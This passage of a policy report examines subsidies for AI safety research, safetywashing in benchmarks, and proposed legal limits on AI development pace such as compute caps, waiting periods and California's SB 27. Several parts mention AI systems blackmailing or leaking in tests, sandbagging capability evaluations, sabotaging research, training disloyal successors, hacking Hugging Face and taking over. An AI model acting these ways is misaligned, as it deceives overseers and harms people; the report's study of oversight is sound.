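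Companies have also collected the Orphan Drug Act's benefits for drugs that already sell well for common diseases. A manufacturer can seek orphan status for a rare use of such a drug, as happened with the arthritis drug Humira. This was possible even though the main test is fairly objective, since a disease normally counts as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 Americans. Officials have no similar number for deciding whether a project counts as AI safety.

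### Does safety research make AI safer?

Even if the work is new and the researchers sincerely call it safety research, a funder needs a way to tell whether it helped. The usual method is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and combined them into a single capability score that captured about 71 per cent of the variation between the models. They compared each model's rank on this score with its rank on various safety tests. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean the two rankings were identical, while a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

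| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups of people alike | 33.2% |
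| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, and several of the safety tests were about as closely correlated with capability. A developer can raise its score on these tests by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They warn that researchers applying for grants face the same temptation.

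A property with a high correlation still matters, since a model with fewer misconceptions gives less bad advice. But the correlation suggests that the problem will shrink as models improve, whether or not anyone funds safety research. Money spent on it therefore adds little, even if the project succeeds. The properties in the bottom rows of the table are better candidates for funding because they get worse as models improve.

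Small changes in scoring can reverse the result. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The correlation between calibration and accuracy was 95.5 per cent when calibration was measured with the Brier score, a common formula, and 20.1 per cent when it was measured with a formula that leaves accuracy out. A funder that used the Brier score would mostly reward knowledge.

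Later work on newer models makes the picture more complicated. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, shows a model records of agents' actions and asks whether each was unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

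F1 = 2π/(1 + π).

In R-Judge, the share of unsafe records (π) is 0.527, so a program that flags every record as unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. A prize for the best F1 score could therefore go to a system that flags everything.

The link with capability also depended on the measure. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but the share of safe records that a model correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. The same models also ranked very differently across benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was the least likely of 18 models to complete harmful tasks but the worst at recognising harmless records. It may have been too weak to finish the harmful tasks.

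In a separate test with fictional scenarios, more capable models were more likely to blackmail or leak information. This supports the argument in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) that a more capable model can be less safe, since GPT-5, for example, can help with weapon designs that GPT-2 could not have produced.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, found that training aimed specifically at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerabilities substantially more than general improvements in capability would predict. Targeted safety work can therefore produce safety gains that ordinary progress does not, even though many popular tests are poor at detecting them.

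### Capability spillovers

A capability spillover is the amount by which safety research also makes AI more capable. It is a bigger problem than relabelling, which only wastes money, because a large spillover can make the danger arrive sooner.

One example is scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check directly. Such supervision may be essential for controlling very advanced AI. But Ren and colleagues found that many of the methods improve performance on question-answering and mathematics, and that people increasingly use the term for techniques that train models to reason better. Training models on human preferences can also make them more capable, because people prefer competent assistants.

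Protection against jailbreaks seems to have a much smaller spillover. It stops people from misusing abilities a model already has, and more capable models were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks in tests by Ren and colleagues. Removing a model's knowledge of biological weapons makes it less capable in one narrow area. These examples suggest that funders could choose projects with low spillovers, but Ren and colleagues caution that plausible arguments about which fields are separate from capability have often been wrong. They recommend measuring the correlation with capability each time.

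However, a correlation across models shows only that capable models score well on a test, not that research on the test made models more capable. To measure that spillover directly, someone would have to apply a safety technique to a model and compare its general abilities before and after. Even this comparison would miss ideas that help later projects.

A 20 per cent tax credit for safety work will probably draw companies first to projects that were already almost profitable, and those tend to be the ones that also improve the product. A grant committee is slower, but it can deliberately choose work that no company would profit from. Its choices are therefore more likely to be work that would not have happened otherwise, and less likely to improve AI products as well.

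### What holds safety research back?

A larger budget helps only if money can buy whatever is in short supply. The studies of tax credits measure spending, which can rise without any increase in research. If the $120 million in the earlier example pushes salaries up by 10 per cent, it buys only as much work as about $109 million would have bought at the old salaries. The same $24 million of public money then adds about $9 million of research instead of $20 million.

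Bloom and colleagues consider tax credits and direct funding most productive in the short run, but expect training and immigration of skilled people to matter more in the long run. AI safety funders also face a shortage of skilled people, and Coefficient Giving has said that staff time limits it more than money does. Training takes years, so its value depends on how soon dangerous systems arrive.

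Safety researchers with enough funding may still lack compute. In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn anonymously that it never received anything close to 20 per cent (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). Managers also routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, the 1 to 2 per cent that Arbel cites matches the figure in a later investigation by The New Yorker.

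The promise was so vague that OpenAI could have claimed for years to be keeping it. Nobody told the team whether it meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little until the last year. The team published one notable study, in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips prevented more ambitious work.

A modest subsidy might not have changed this, since OpenAI could afford the chips but preferred to use them for something else. This conflict doesn't arise when a funder gives compute directly to outside researchers, or when the law sets a minimum share for safety work.

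Outside researchers are also limited by their access to the models. Wang and colleagues, who describe themselves as independent researchers, tested commercial models through the same online connections that customers use. This let them find serious flaws in popular benchmarks, but they could not fully control which version of a model answered, so nobody can repeat the experiments exactly. Many kinds of research require access to a model's internal workings or to an unreleased system. A government grant can buy that access only if the developer agrees to sell it.

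Good ideas may be the scarcest input to safety research, and they are the hardest to count. Funders can pay for many more tests of known failures, but it is less clear that they can buy a method for detecting an AI system that deliberately hides its aims, because nobody knows which research would produce that method.

AI systems that do research could relieve some of these shortages. Arbel notes that developers can already use models to audit the behaviour of other models, which often makes the audited models more robust. In one benchmark that Wang and colleagues ran, a small OpenAI model graded how much of each harmful task the tested agents had completed. As AI takes over more of this work, a funder can expand a project by buying compute instead of searching for another specialist, so each dollar may buy more research.

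The gain from AI depends on how much of the work people still have to do. Suppose human checking takes up a fifth of a project's time and AI makes the other four-fifths ten times faster. The project then takes 28 per cent of the original time, making it about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only five times as fast, unless people also checked faster.

It is hard to skip checking the work of research agents. *Beyond the Leaderboard* reports that an agent's skill with tools reveals little about how often it proceeds on unwarranted assumptions when its instructions are unclear. An agent that runs experiments flawlessly may therefore still run the wrong ones. Safety benchmarks are also flawed, so thousands of agents could raise an R-Judge score without making anything safer.

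AI researchers also need compute, which developers can use for capability research instead. Cheap research labour lets a safety budget fund more work, but it does the same for a much larger capability budget. Whether safety research advances faster than capability research depends on how developers divide compute between them and how quickly people can check the results.

### How supporters of rewards reply

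Arbel accepts that the difficulty of separating safety research from capability research is the most serious objection to a tax credit. Arbel's plan with Eyal-Cohen includes audits and formal attestations. Arbel adds that companies already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so it would make no sense for them to risk their reputations on an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy.

This is a good argument against one kind of abuse, but relabelling doesn't need an elaborate scheme. A company can keep doing the same work and describe it differently on a form.

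Audits seem to reduce the problem. Error and fraud in British research tax reliefs fell from 17.6 to 9.9 per cent in a year after the government tightened its rules and checks, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025). BDO's *Is HMRC's progress in tackling fraud and error in R&D claims* gives an estimate of 5.9 per cent for 2024–25. The National Audit Office still qualified its opinion on the tax authority's 2025–26 accounts because of the remaining errors.

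Strict checks can also harm legitimate claimants. TaxWatch's *Are small businesses tax dodgers or tax victims?* notes that tribunals have found that the authority wrongly refused some legitimate claims. A small safety organisation may decide that a credit isn't worth a long dispute.

Relabelling should be easier to deter in the AI industry because only a few companies train the most capable models. Chen and colleagues found that a government can raise the cost of relabelling by concentrating its audits on fewer firms. With help from technical experts, tax officials could examine every large claim from a frontier developer instead of sampling at random from tens of thousands of claims.

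Another reply is to pay only for increases in safety spending. The government could then get the same $20 million of new work for $4 million, as the last row of the credit table shows. But if the credit rewards increases over the previous year, $20 million of extra spending earns $4 million now and raises next year's baseline by $20 million, which costs the company $4 million in future credits, so it gains little except getting the money earlier. A baseline fixed in advance avoids this, although it becomes outdated in a fast-growing industry. The American research credit also rewards only increases, and Bloom and colleagues give this as the main reason it lowers the cost of research by only about 5 per cent.

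Paying for results avoids having to define safety spending, but it works only as well as the test used to measure them. A funder could test the same model before and after applying a technique, pay for the improvement in safety, and deduct any gain in general capability. It could also keep the test questions secret and check that no trivial strategy, such as always answering "unsafe", earns the payment. Ren and colleagues found that researchers often ignore informal agreements to hold the model constant. A payment contract could enforce that condition, at least for failures that someone already knows how to test.

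Supporters can also concede that a good deal of the money would be wasted. If $24 million of public money buys only $15 million of new research, a billion dollars buys $625 million. The programme is still worth its cost if that research lowers the chance of extinction by one in 3.4 million. Spillovers are harder to dismiss, because research that hastens dangerous systems could increase the overall risk, and a larger budget would then increase it further.

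## What would a legal limit on the pace of AI development look like?

A legal limit has to restrict something officials can measure, but the pace of AI development has no agreed measure. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing means as a policy, and expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 are specific enough to compare, and developers could get around each one in a different way.

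| Limit | What officials would measure | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Whether a developer is improving its most capable models at all | Prepare improvements for the day the pause ends |
| Cap on research compute | The share of compute that goes to capability research | Label research as something else, or use chips outside the accounts |
| Waiting period | The age of the models that help with research | Use a new model that is too small for the rule to cover |
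| Ceiling on capability | A test score | Improve abilities that the test misses |
| Ceiling on assessed risk | Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe | Put pressure on the experts |
| Approval before release | Whatever the regulator examines | Keep using the model inside the company |

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) points out that a law can slow AI development only by reducing an input, such as compute or labour, or by making developers use their inputs less efficiently. Most proposals rely on compute because it is the easiest input to count, and existing laws use it to decide which developers they cover. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) gives the usual reasons for using compute: it roughly tracks capability, companies can measure it early in a project, and outsiders can check it.

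### A pause

The AI Futures Project would start with the bluntest option, a temporary ban on improving the most capable models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce the ban by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Auditors would then only have to look for signs of research, without deciding how much research to allow. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could impose the ban with almost no preparation, but treats it as a stopgap until a rule that lets training resume is in place.

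A pause can stop experiments more easily than it can stop engineers from designing new methods on paper. A company can also save its customers' conversations during the pause to use as training data. The new methods and data would speed up progress once the pause ended. Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to halt development and resume it later from a worse position, and Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

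In December, California lawmakers introduced a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, as KTVU reported in *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

### Caps on research compute

A milder rule would let capability research continue but limit its share of a company's compute. In August, the AI Futures Project proposed requiring companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that they publish. That leaves at most 5 per cent for capability research. The group assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute for capability research would, so the rule would work roughly like a 10 per cent cap.

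The minimum for customers is necessary because a minimum for safety research might not slow development on its own. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute between customers, safety research and capability research. If the developer takes the extra safety compute from the customers' share, each new capability arrives on the same date as before. It arrives later only if the compute comes from capability research.

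Larsen and Dean's plan, published in November, is simpler. It caps capability research directly, at a suggested 15 per cent of compute. In their worked example, which uses a slightly looser cap, a company cuts capability research from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute. The share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent, and the shares for other research and for detecting misuse nearly triple.

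Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability driven by AI doing AI research, by a year. They call this a rough estimate, and a simplified calculation shows what it is sensitive to. Suppose a company's research compute doubles every T months, and a cap cuts its share of the total from s₀ to s₁. The company then reaches any given amount of research compute later by

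D = T × log₂(s₀/s₁).

A cut from 66 to 15 per cent sets the company back by 2.1 doublings of research compute. The delay is about 13 months if that compute doubles every six months, or about 26 months if it doubles every year. Better algorithms shorten the delay, as faster doubling would, because they let a company do more with each chip.

Any cap on the share of compute used for capability research becomes weaker as a company acquires more chips. A company that acquires 4.4 times as many chips can do as much capability research under the 15 per cent cap as it did before. The government would have to keep lowering the percentage to prevent this, or cap the amount of compute instead of the share.

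Larsen and Dean do not expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to set up something more durable.

Under a proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, analysts would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Only if a company crossed a threshold would the government give it incentives to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers or developing new applications. Companies would avoid an unnecessary limit if the danger never appeared, but someone would have to notice in time that a threshold had been crossed.

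### Waiting periods

Amodei's outline for AI legislation includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" and treats them as separate from limits on the pace of frontier AI development in general. Such a speed limit would weaken the feedback loop in which each model helps build a better one. A waiting period would do this by keeping new models out of AI research for a fixed time. The AI Futures Project suggests nine months.

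The effect of a waiting period depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose capability rises 14 points a year, as in the example at the start of this report. With a nine-month wait, the models that help with research are 10.5 points behind the newest ones. If AI assistance speeds up progress to 42 points a year, the gap widens to 31.5 points. The rule therefore restricts companies most when self-improvement is fastest. Someone who doubts that rapid self-improvement will happen can accept the rule more easily, because they would expect it to restrict companies only slightly.

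A waiting period also means the public gets each model before the company can use it to build the next one. Today, companies can use a model internally for months before anyone outside sees it. The delay would also postpone the point at which a badly aligned model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), AI Futures Project researchers elifland and romeo rate compute caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better. They would combine the two, since a cap slows development immediately and a waiting period matters more later. They also discuss a freeze, which bars companies from using any model above a fixed capability level for AI research, however old the model is.

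To enforce any of these rules, auditors must decide which uses of a model count as AI research. Asking a model to repair the billing system clearly does not count, but asking it to speed up a program that both trains models and serves customers may.

### California's SB 27

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, contains a research cap and a waiting period. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, and its sponsors include Attorney General Rob Bonta, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The bill is still a proposal. The legislature begins work in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

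The most detailed early analysis is *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project. Both limits would start on 1 April 2027 and apply to a "very large frontier developer". This is a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

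The waiting period would begin when the developer last changed the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. During this period, the developer could train the model further, evaluate it, sell access to it, or run it for safety and security. The developer could not use the model to automate frontier research or use the model's output to materially improve its training methods.

The bill leaves its two most important numbers blank, the percentage for the cap and the length of the waiting period. From July 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services could also restrict the rate of progress in other ways or set a minimum share of compute for safety. A developer that broke the rules would face fines of up to $1 million or a still unspecified percentage of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, for each violation and each day.

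Lifland and colleagues think the bill might "quite optimistically" gain about a year, but they have found serious loopholes. The most important is that neither limit covers models below 10²⁵ operations. Algorithms improve so fast that a new model just below the threshold may outperform larger models old enough to have cleared a waiting period of several months. A company could then do its research with small new models and hardly slow down. The law firm Cravath makes the same point about compute thresholds in general. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a model on another model's outputs and gets strong capabilities with a fraction of the compute.

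A developer could also leave the research to start-ups that buy access to its newest model. Their work wouldn't count towards the developer's cap or waiting period, and the developer might still get the results. Removing or revising the exemption for small models, as Lifland and colleagues recommend, would close the first loophole but not this one.

In *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the bill and endorses it, though he expects good objections to its main provisions. He would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier because he feared that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks self-improving AI is close enough to justify that risk.

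A federal law could also override SB 27. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody has formally introduced the bill. Amodei instead wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

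### Ceilings on capability

Compute caps and waiting periods restrict the research process, so their effect on the resulting models is uncertain. A capability ceiling restricts the models directly. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring capability with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and including some private tests that companies cannot prepare for. It would use the scores to adjust the compute minimums.

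A developer could evade a ceiling by making its model underperform on the tests. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to catch most such attempts. Auditors could briefly train the model on the tested tasks, which tends to bring out hidden ability, and have AI systems search the developer's research records for signs that it trained the model to fail.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a simpler measure called perplexity. After pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model can predict the next fragment of a text from what came before. Testers give it text it has never seen and note the probability p that it gave to each fragment that actually came next. The average over N fragments is the loss:

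L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p, and perplexity = e^L.

A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely text fragments. Lower numbers are better, so a legal limit on capability would set a minimum allowed loss.

A law could set limits based on a model's loss on code kept out of its training data. OpenAI already tests its models this way, using internal code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7), according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss fell to about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests that companies voluntarily agree on a series of limits and not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a specific milestone.

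Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it also reflects better algorithms. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of the evaluator METR who prefers perplexity for this reason. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with half the chips, a limit on compute becomes looser, but a limit on perplexity does not.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with his own company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, because it misses much of what makes a model capable and companies could easily game it. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so the numbers can't be compared.

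Kaplan worries most about reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well. Perplexity does not measure this stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, for example, have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. A company that had reached the limit could put all its effort into reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns that the result might be more dangerous.

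In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a legal limit on perplexity. Among downloadable models that reason step by step, those with the same perplexity improved 52 per cent as fast as the best models overall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 to 75 per cent. On this evidence, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect would probably be smaller, because companies would work harder on the later stages of training. Ivanov also cautions that the trend may not hold for the leading companies' private models.

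These objections make perplexity a poor limit on its own, but it could be useful alongside a broader capability index. To game both, a developer would have to hold back the pretrained model and hide what later training added.

### Ceilings on assessed risk

All these measures are proxies for the danger that a limit is meant to reduce. The AI Futures Project's most ambitious option would regulate the danger directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require it to stay below a ceiling.

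The group's example is 1 per cent per company per month. It assumes that racing ahead would carry a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that the rule could reduce this to about 40 per cent. If three companies each run an independent 1 per cent risk every month, the combined risk after n months is

1 − 0.99³ⁿ,

which reaches 40 per cent after 17 months. The AI Futures Project admits that this is enormously high. American aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

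A monthly ceiling on risk does not cap the total. By the formula, three companies that obeyed the rule for two years would run a combined risk of about 51 per cent, and a fourth company would raise it further. To cap the total, a regulator would need to lower the monthly ceiling as development took longer or more companies joined.

A risk ceiling has the advantage of rewarding any precaution that works. A company that caught its model trying to train a disloyal successor could lower its assessed risk by withdrawing that model, which a compute cap would not reward. A risk ceiling would also give companies a reason to agree on safer designs that cost ten times as much to run, because that would lower everyone's risk.

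The disadvantage is that nobody can check the estimate against a record of past catastrophes. Companies would lobby the assessors, and a government could use a disputed judgement to punish a company it disliked. A compute cap is easier to apply evenly because the same percentage binds everyone.

### Power to block a model

Several members of Congress have proposed giving officials the power to stop individual models. The publication Transformer compared the three main proposals, none of which is law, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

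Only the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The MONITOR Act is a licensing bill that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act relies on evaluations and the power to block, and sets no binding federal safety standards.

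A government that requires approval before release can delay a model for a long time by blocking it, but if every model passes, development continues at full speed. Approval at that stage also comes too late to prevent self-improvement, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one. To prevent that, the government would need the power to stop training or internal use, and inspectors who know when either is happening.

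### How officials would check

A legal limit would need inspectors, because a company that obeys it loses ground to one that only pretends to. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that compute is a good place for them to start, because technical measurements can confirm how much there is and few companies have enough to matter. But counting chips doesn't show what they are used for.

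Larsen and Dean propose a system of audited compute accounts. Each company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, which model and data it used, and how long it ran. AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company would publish the totals in a report, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify them. The report would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities.

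The accounts need a common unit because chips differ in power. Suppose half of a company's chips are new, each new chip does three times the work of an old one, and the company uses all the new chips for research. Research then takes 50 per cent of the chips but 75 per cent of the computing power. SB 27 lets each developer choose how to measure operations, so a developer could pick the method that gives the lowest research share.

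On the plan's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that this basic system would not stop a company determined to cheat. The company could rent chips that never appeared in its logs or misclassify its research. Some customers also have contracts under which the developer keeps no transcripts, so an auditor could count the words a model processed for them but not see what they were about.

Dean and Larsen think additional safeguards could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If this means 6 per cent of all compute, a company that reported using 15 per cent for capability research might be using 21 per cent, two-fifths more than the cap allows. That error is large, but 21 per cent is still far below the 66 per cent in their example without a cap.

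Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, could check what the logs don't record. They can ask an engineer what a project is for and compare the answer with the code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans to give evaluators from several organisations the same access as its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the company's compute allocation.

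Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, but it did so voluntarily. AB 1, another California bill from December, would place outside auditors in major AI companies by law (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). A legal right of access matters most when evaluators find something the company would prefer to hide.

SB 27 is weak on verification. Its cap would start in April 2027, but the compute reports would not need independent verification until October 2028, and the regulator would have no power to audit in the meantime. California would have to rely on the companies' own figures for those 18 months.

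### Separating safety research from capability research

Even with verification, a limit would face the problem that makes safety research hard to subsidise, which is telling it apart from capability research. Tax officials would have to decide whether a project deserves a credit, and auditors under a compute cap would have to decide whether it counts towards the limit. Companies would have a much stronger reason to mislabel their work under a limit, because doing so would let them do extra capability research that their rivals cannot.

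Larsen and Dean count any work that makes AI more capable as capability research, even if it also makes AI safer. This protects the limit, but it penalises some valuable safety work. A project on supervising advanced AI that also improved a model's reasoning would have to compete with ordinary capability research for the same 15 per cent of compute.

The AI Futures Project's August proposal avoids most of this sorting by requiring companies to publish the results of all work done with their safety compute and, with some exceptions, the code. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published its work, which is much easier than judging the work's purpose.

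Publishing capability research removes a company's private advantage from it, but the research still makes AI more capable once others use it. The rule therefore discourages deliberate cheating better than it prevents accidental spillovers. The group would start with a minimum of about 5 per cent of compute, low enough to be harmless even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. It would raise the minimum to about 25 per cent only if the published work seemed to advance safety without advancing capabilities too much.

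Requiring publication could also make the safety research less useful. The best test of a safety method may be to try it on a company's newest model with its real training code, but the company will not do that if it must reveal the code to rivals. The AI Futures Project would therefore exempt details such as a model's design, and let researchers ask the auditors for further exemptions case by case. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any progress on capabilities was published. Each exemption would require some of the judgement that the rule was meant to avoid, but auditors would have to judge only the disputed parts.

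### An international version

A national limit can last only as long as a country is willing to let foreign developers catch up. The AI Futures Project has therefore also written an international plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to slow down together. The group hopes such an agreement could provide years or even decades of extra time, compared with about one year if the United States acted alone.

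The plan uses similar limits to the domestic proposals but stricter verification, since neither country would trust the other's claims. Before the agreement, the two governments would prepare to convert data centres to run AI models but not train them. Without this preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips until inspectors could monitor them. Companies would have to publish all their AI research, not just their safety research, which would make secret projects harder to hide and capability research less profitable.

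Under a long agreement, countries would keep accumulating chips that they were not using for capability research. If the agreement collapsed, they could use all of those chips for that research and advance very quickly. To guard against this, the plan includes an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction". The two countries would also have to agree on the auditors, whereas the American government could choose them by itself under a domestic law.

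## Would slowing down make AI safer?

A successful limit gives people more time before the next generation of AI arrives. Whether that makes AI safer depends on how researchers and governments use that time and on what goes wrong during it.

### What extra time is for

Money cannot fully replace time in research, because some experiments build on the results of earlier ones. Suppose developing a method for catching deceptive AI systems takes five rounds of experiments, each lasting four months. With twice the budget, researchers could run more experiments per round, but they would have to see the results of each round before planning the next, so the work would still take 20 months. If a dangerous system were due in 12 months, they would need an 8-month delay to have the method ready in time.

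Capability research also has steps that must be done in order, so a general slowdown helps most if safety research is harder than capability research to speed up with more people and chips. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that it is, according to a commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, but nobody has measured the difference.

Governments are slow as well. Congress would first have to pass the SAFE AI Act, and most of its measures would then take 18 months to come into force. The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, says that society may need "the option to buy time", partly to develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Delaying AI development by a few months could give a regulator time to hire its inspectors.

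### From a six-month pause to pacing

According to Longterm Wiki, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023 asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed it, but no leading developer paused. Kelly reports in *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* that other names began to disappear from the list of signatories soon after publication.

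Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the time. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people to any great extent, so researchers could not study the failures they feared. He compares doing safety research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such failures, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

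This is a good argument about alignment research, but the letter's supporters also wanted independent auditing and faster work on AI governance, neither of which required a model capable of deception. More than three years later, the main bills in Congress to regulate frontier AI are still proposals, so an earlier start might have helped.

Two developments changed Amodei's mind in 2026. AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of developing new models. And in July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar aims could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels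 of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His judgement is informed, but no study has measured how much a year of research lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

Amodei had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, along with 1,133 other employees of AI companies at its launch, including OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that he had discussed the "need" for a slower pace with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

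According to Fudan University, Anthropic proposed in 2026 that leading developers coordinate to slow or pause the training of frontier models. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinating the pace of AI development is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### State risk and step risk

Waiting is dangerous if the world is already at risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) analyzes delay using the distinction between state risks and step risks from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A state risk, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, adds up for as long as the world remains vulnerable. A step risk comes with a particular event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and does not grow just because the event happens later.

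A delay exposes people to more state risk, but it can lower a step risk if they use the time to prepare. Let q₀ be the step risk without a delay, q₁ the step risk after a year's wait, and r the state risk during that year. Waiting improves the chance of survival if

(1 − r)(1 − q₁) > 1 − q₀.

Suppose a year of safety work would cut the risk of the next step in AI development from 10 to 8 per cent. Going ahead at once gives a 90 per cent chance of survival. If the yearly risk of waiting is 0.5 per cent, waiting a year gives a 91.5 per cent chance, so it is safer. If the yearly risk is 3 per cent, waiting gives only 89.2 per cent. The two choices are equally safe at a yearly risk of about 2.2 per cent.

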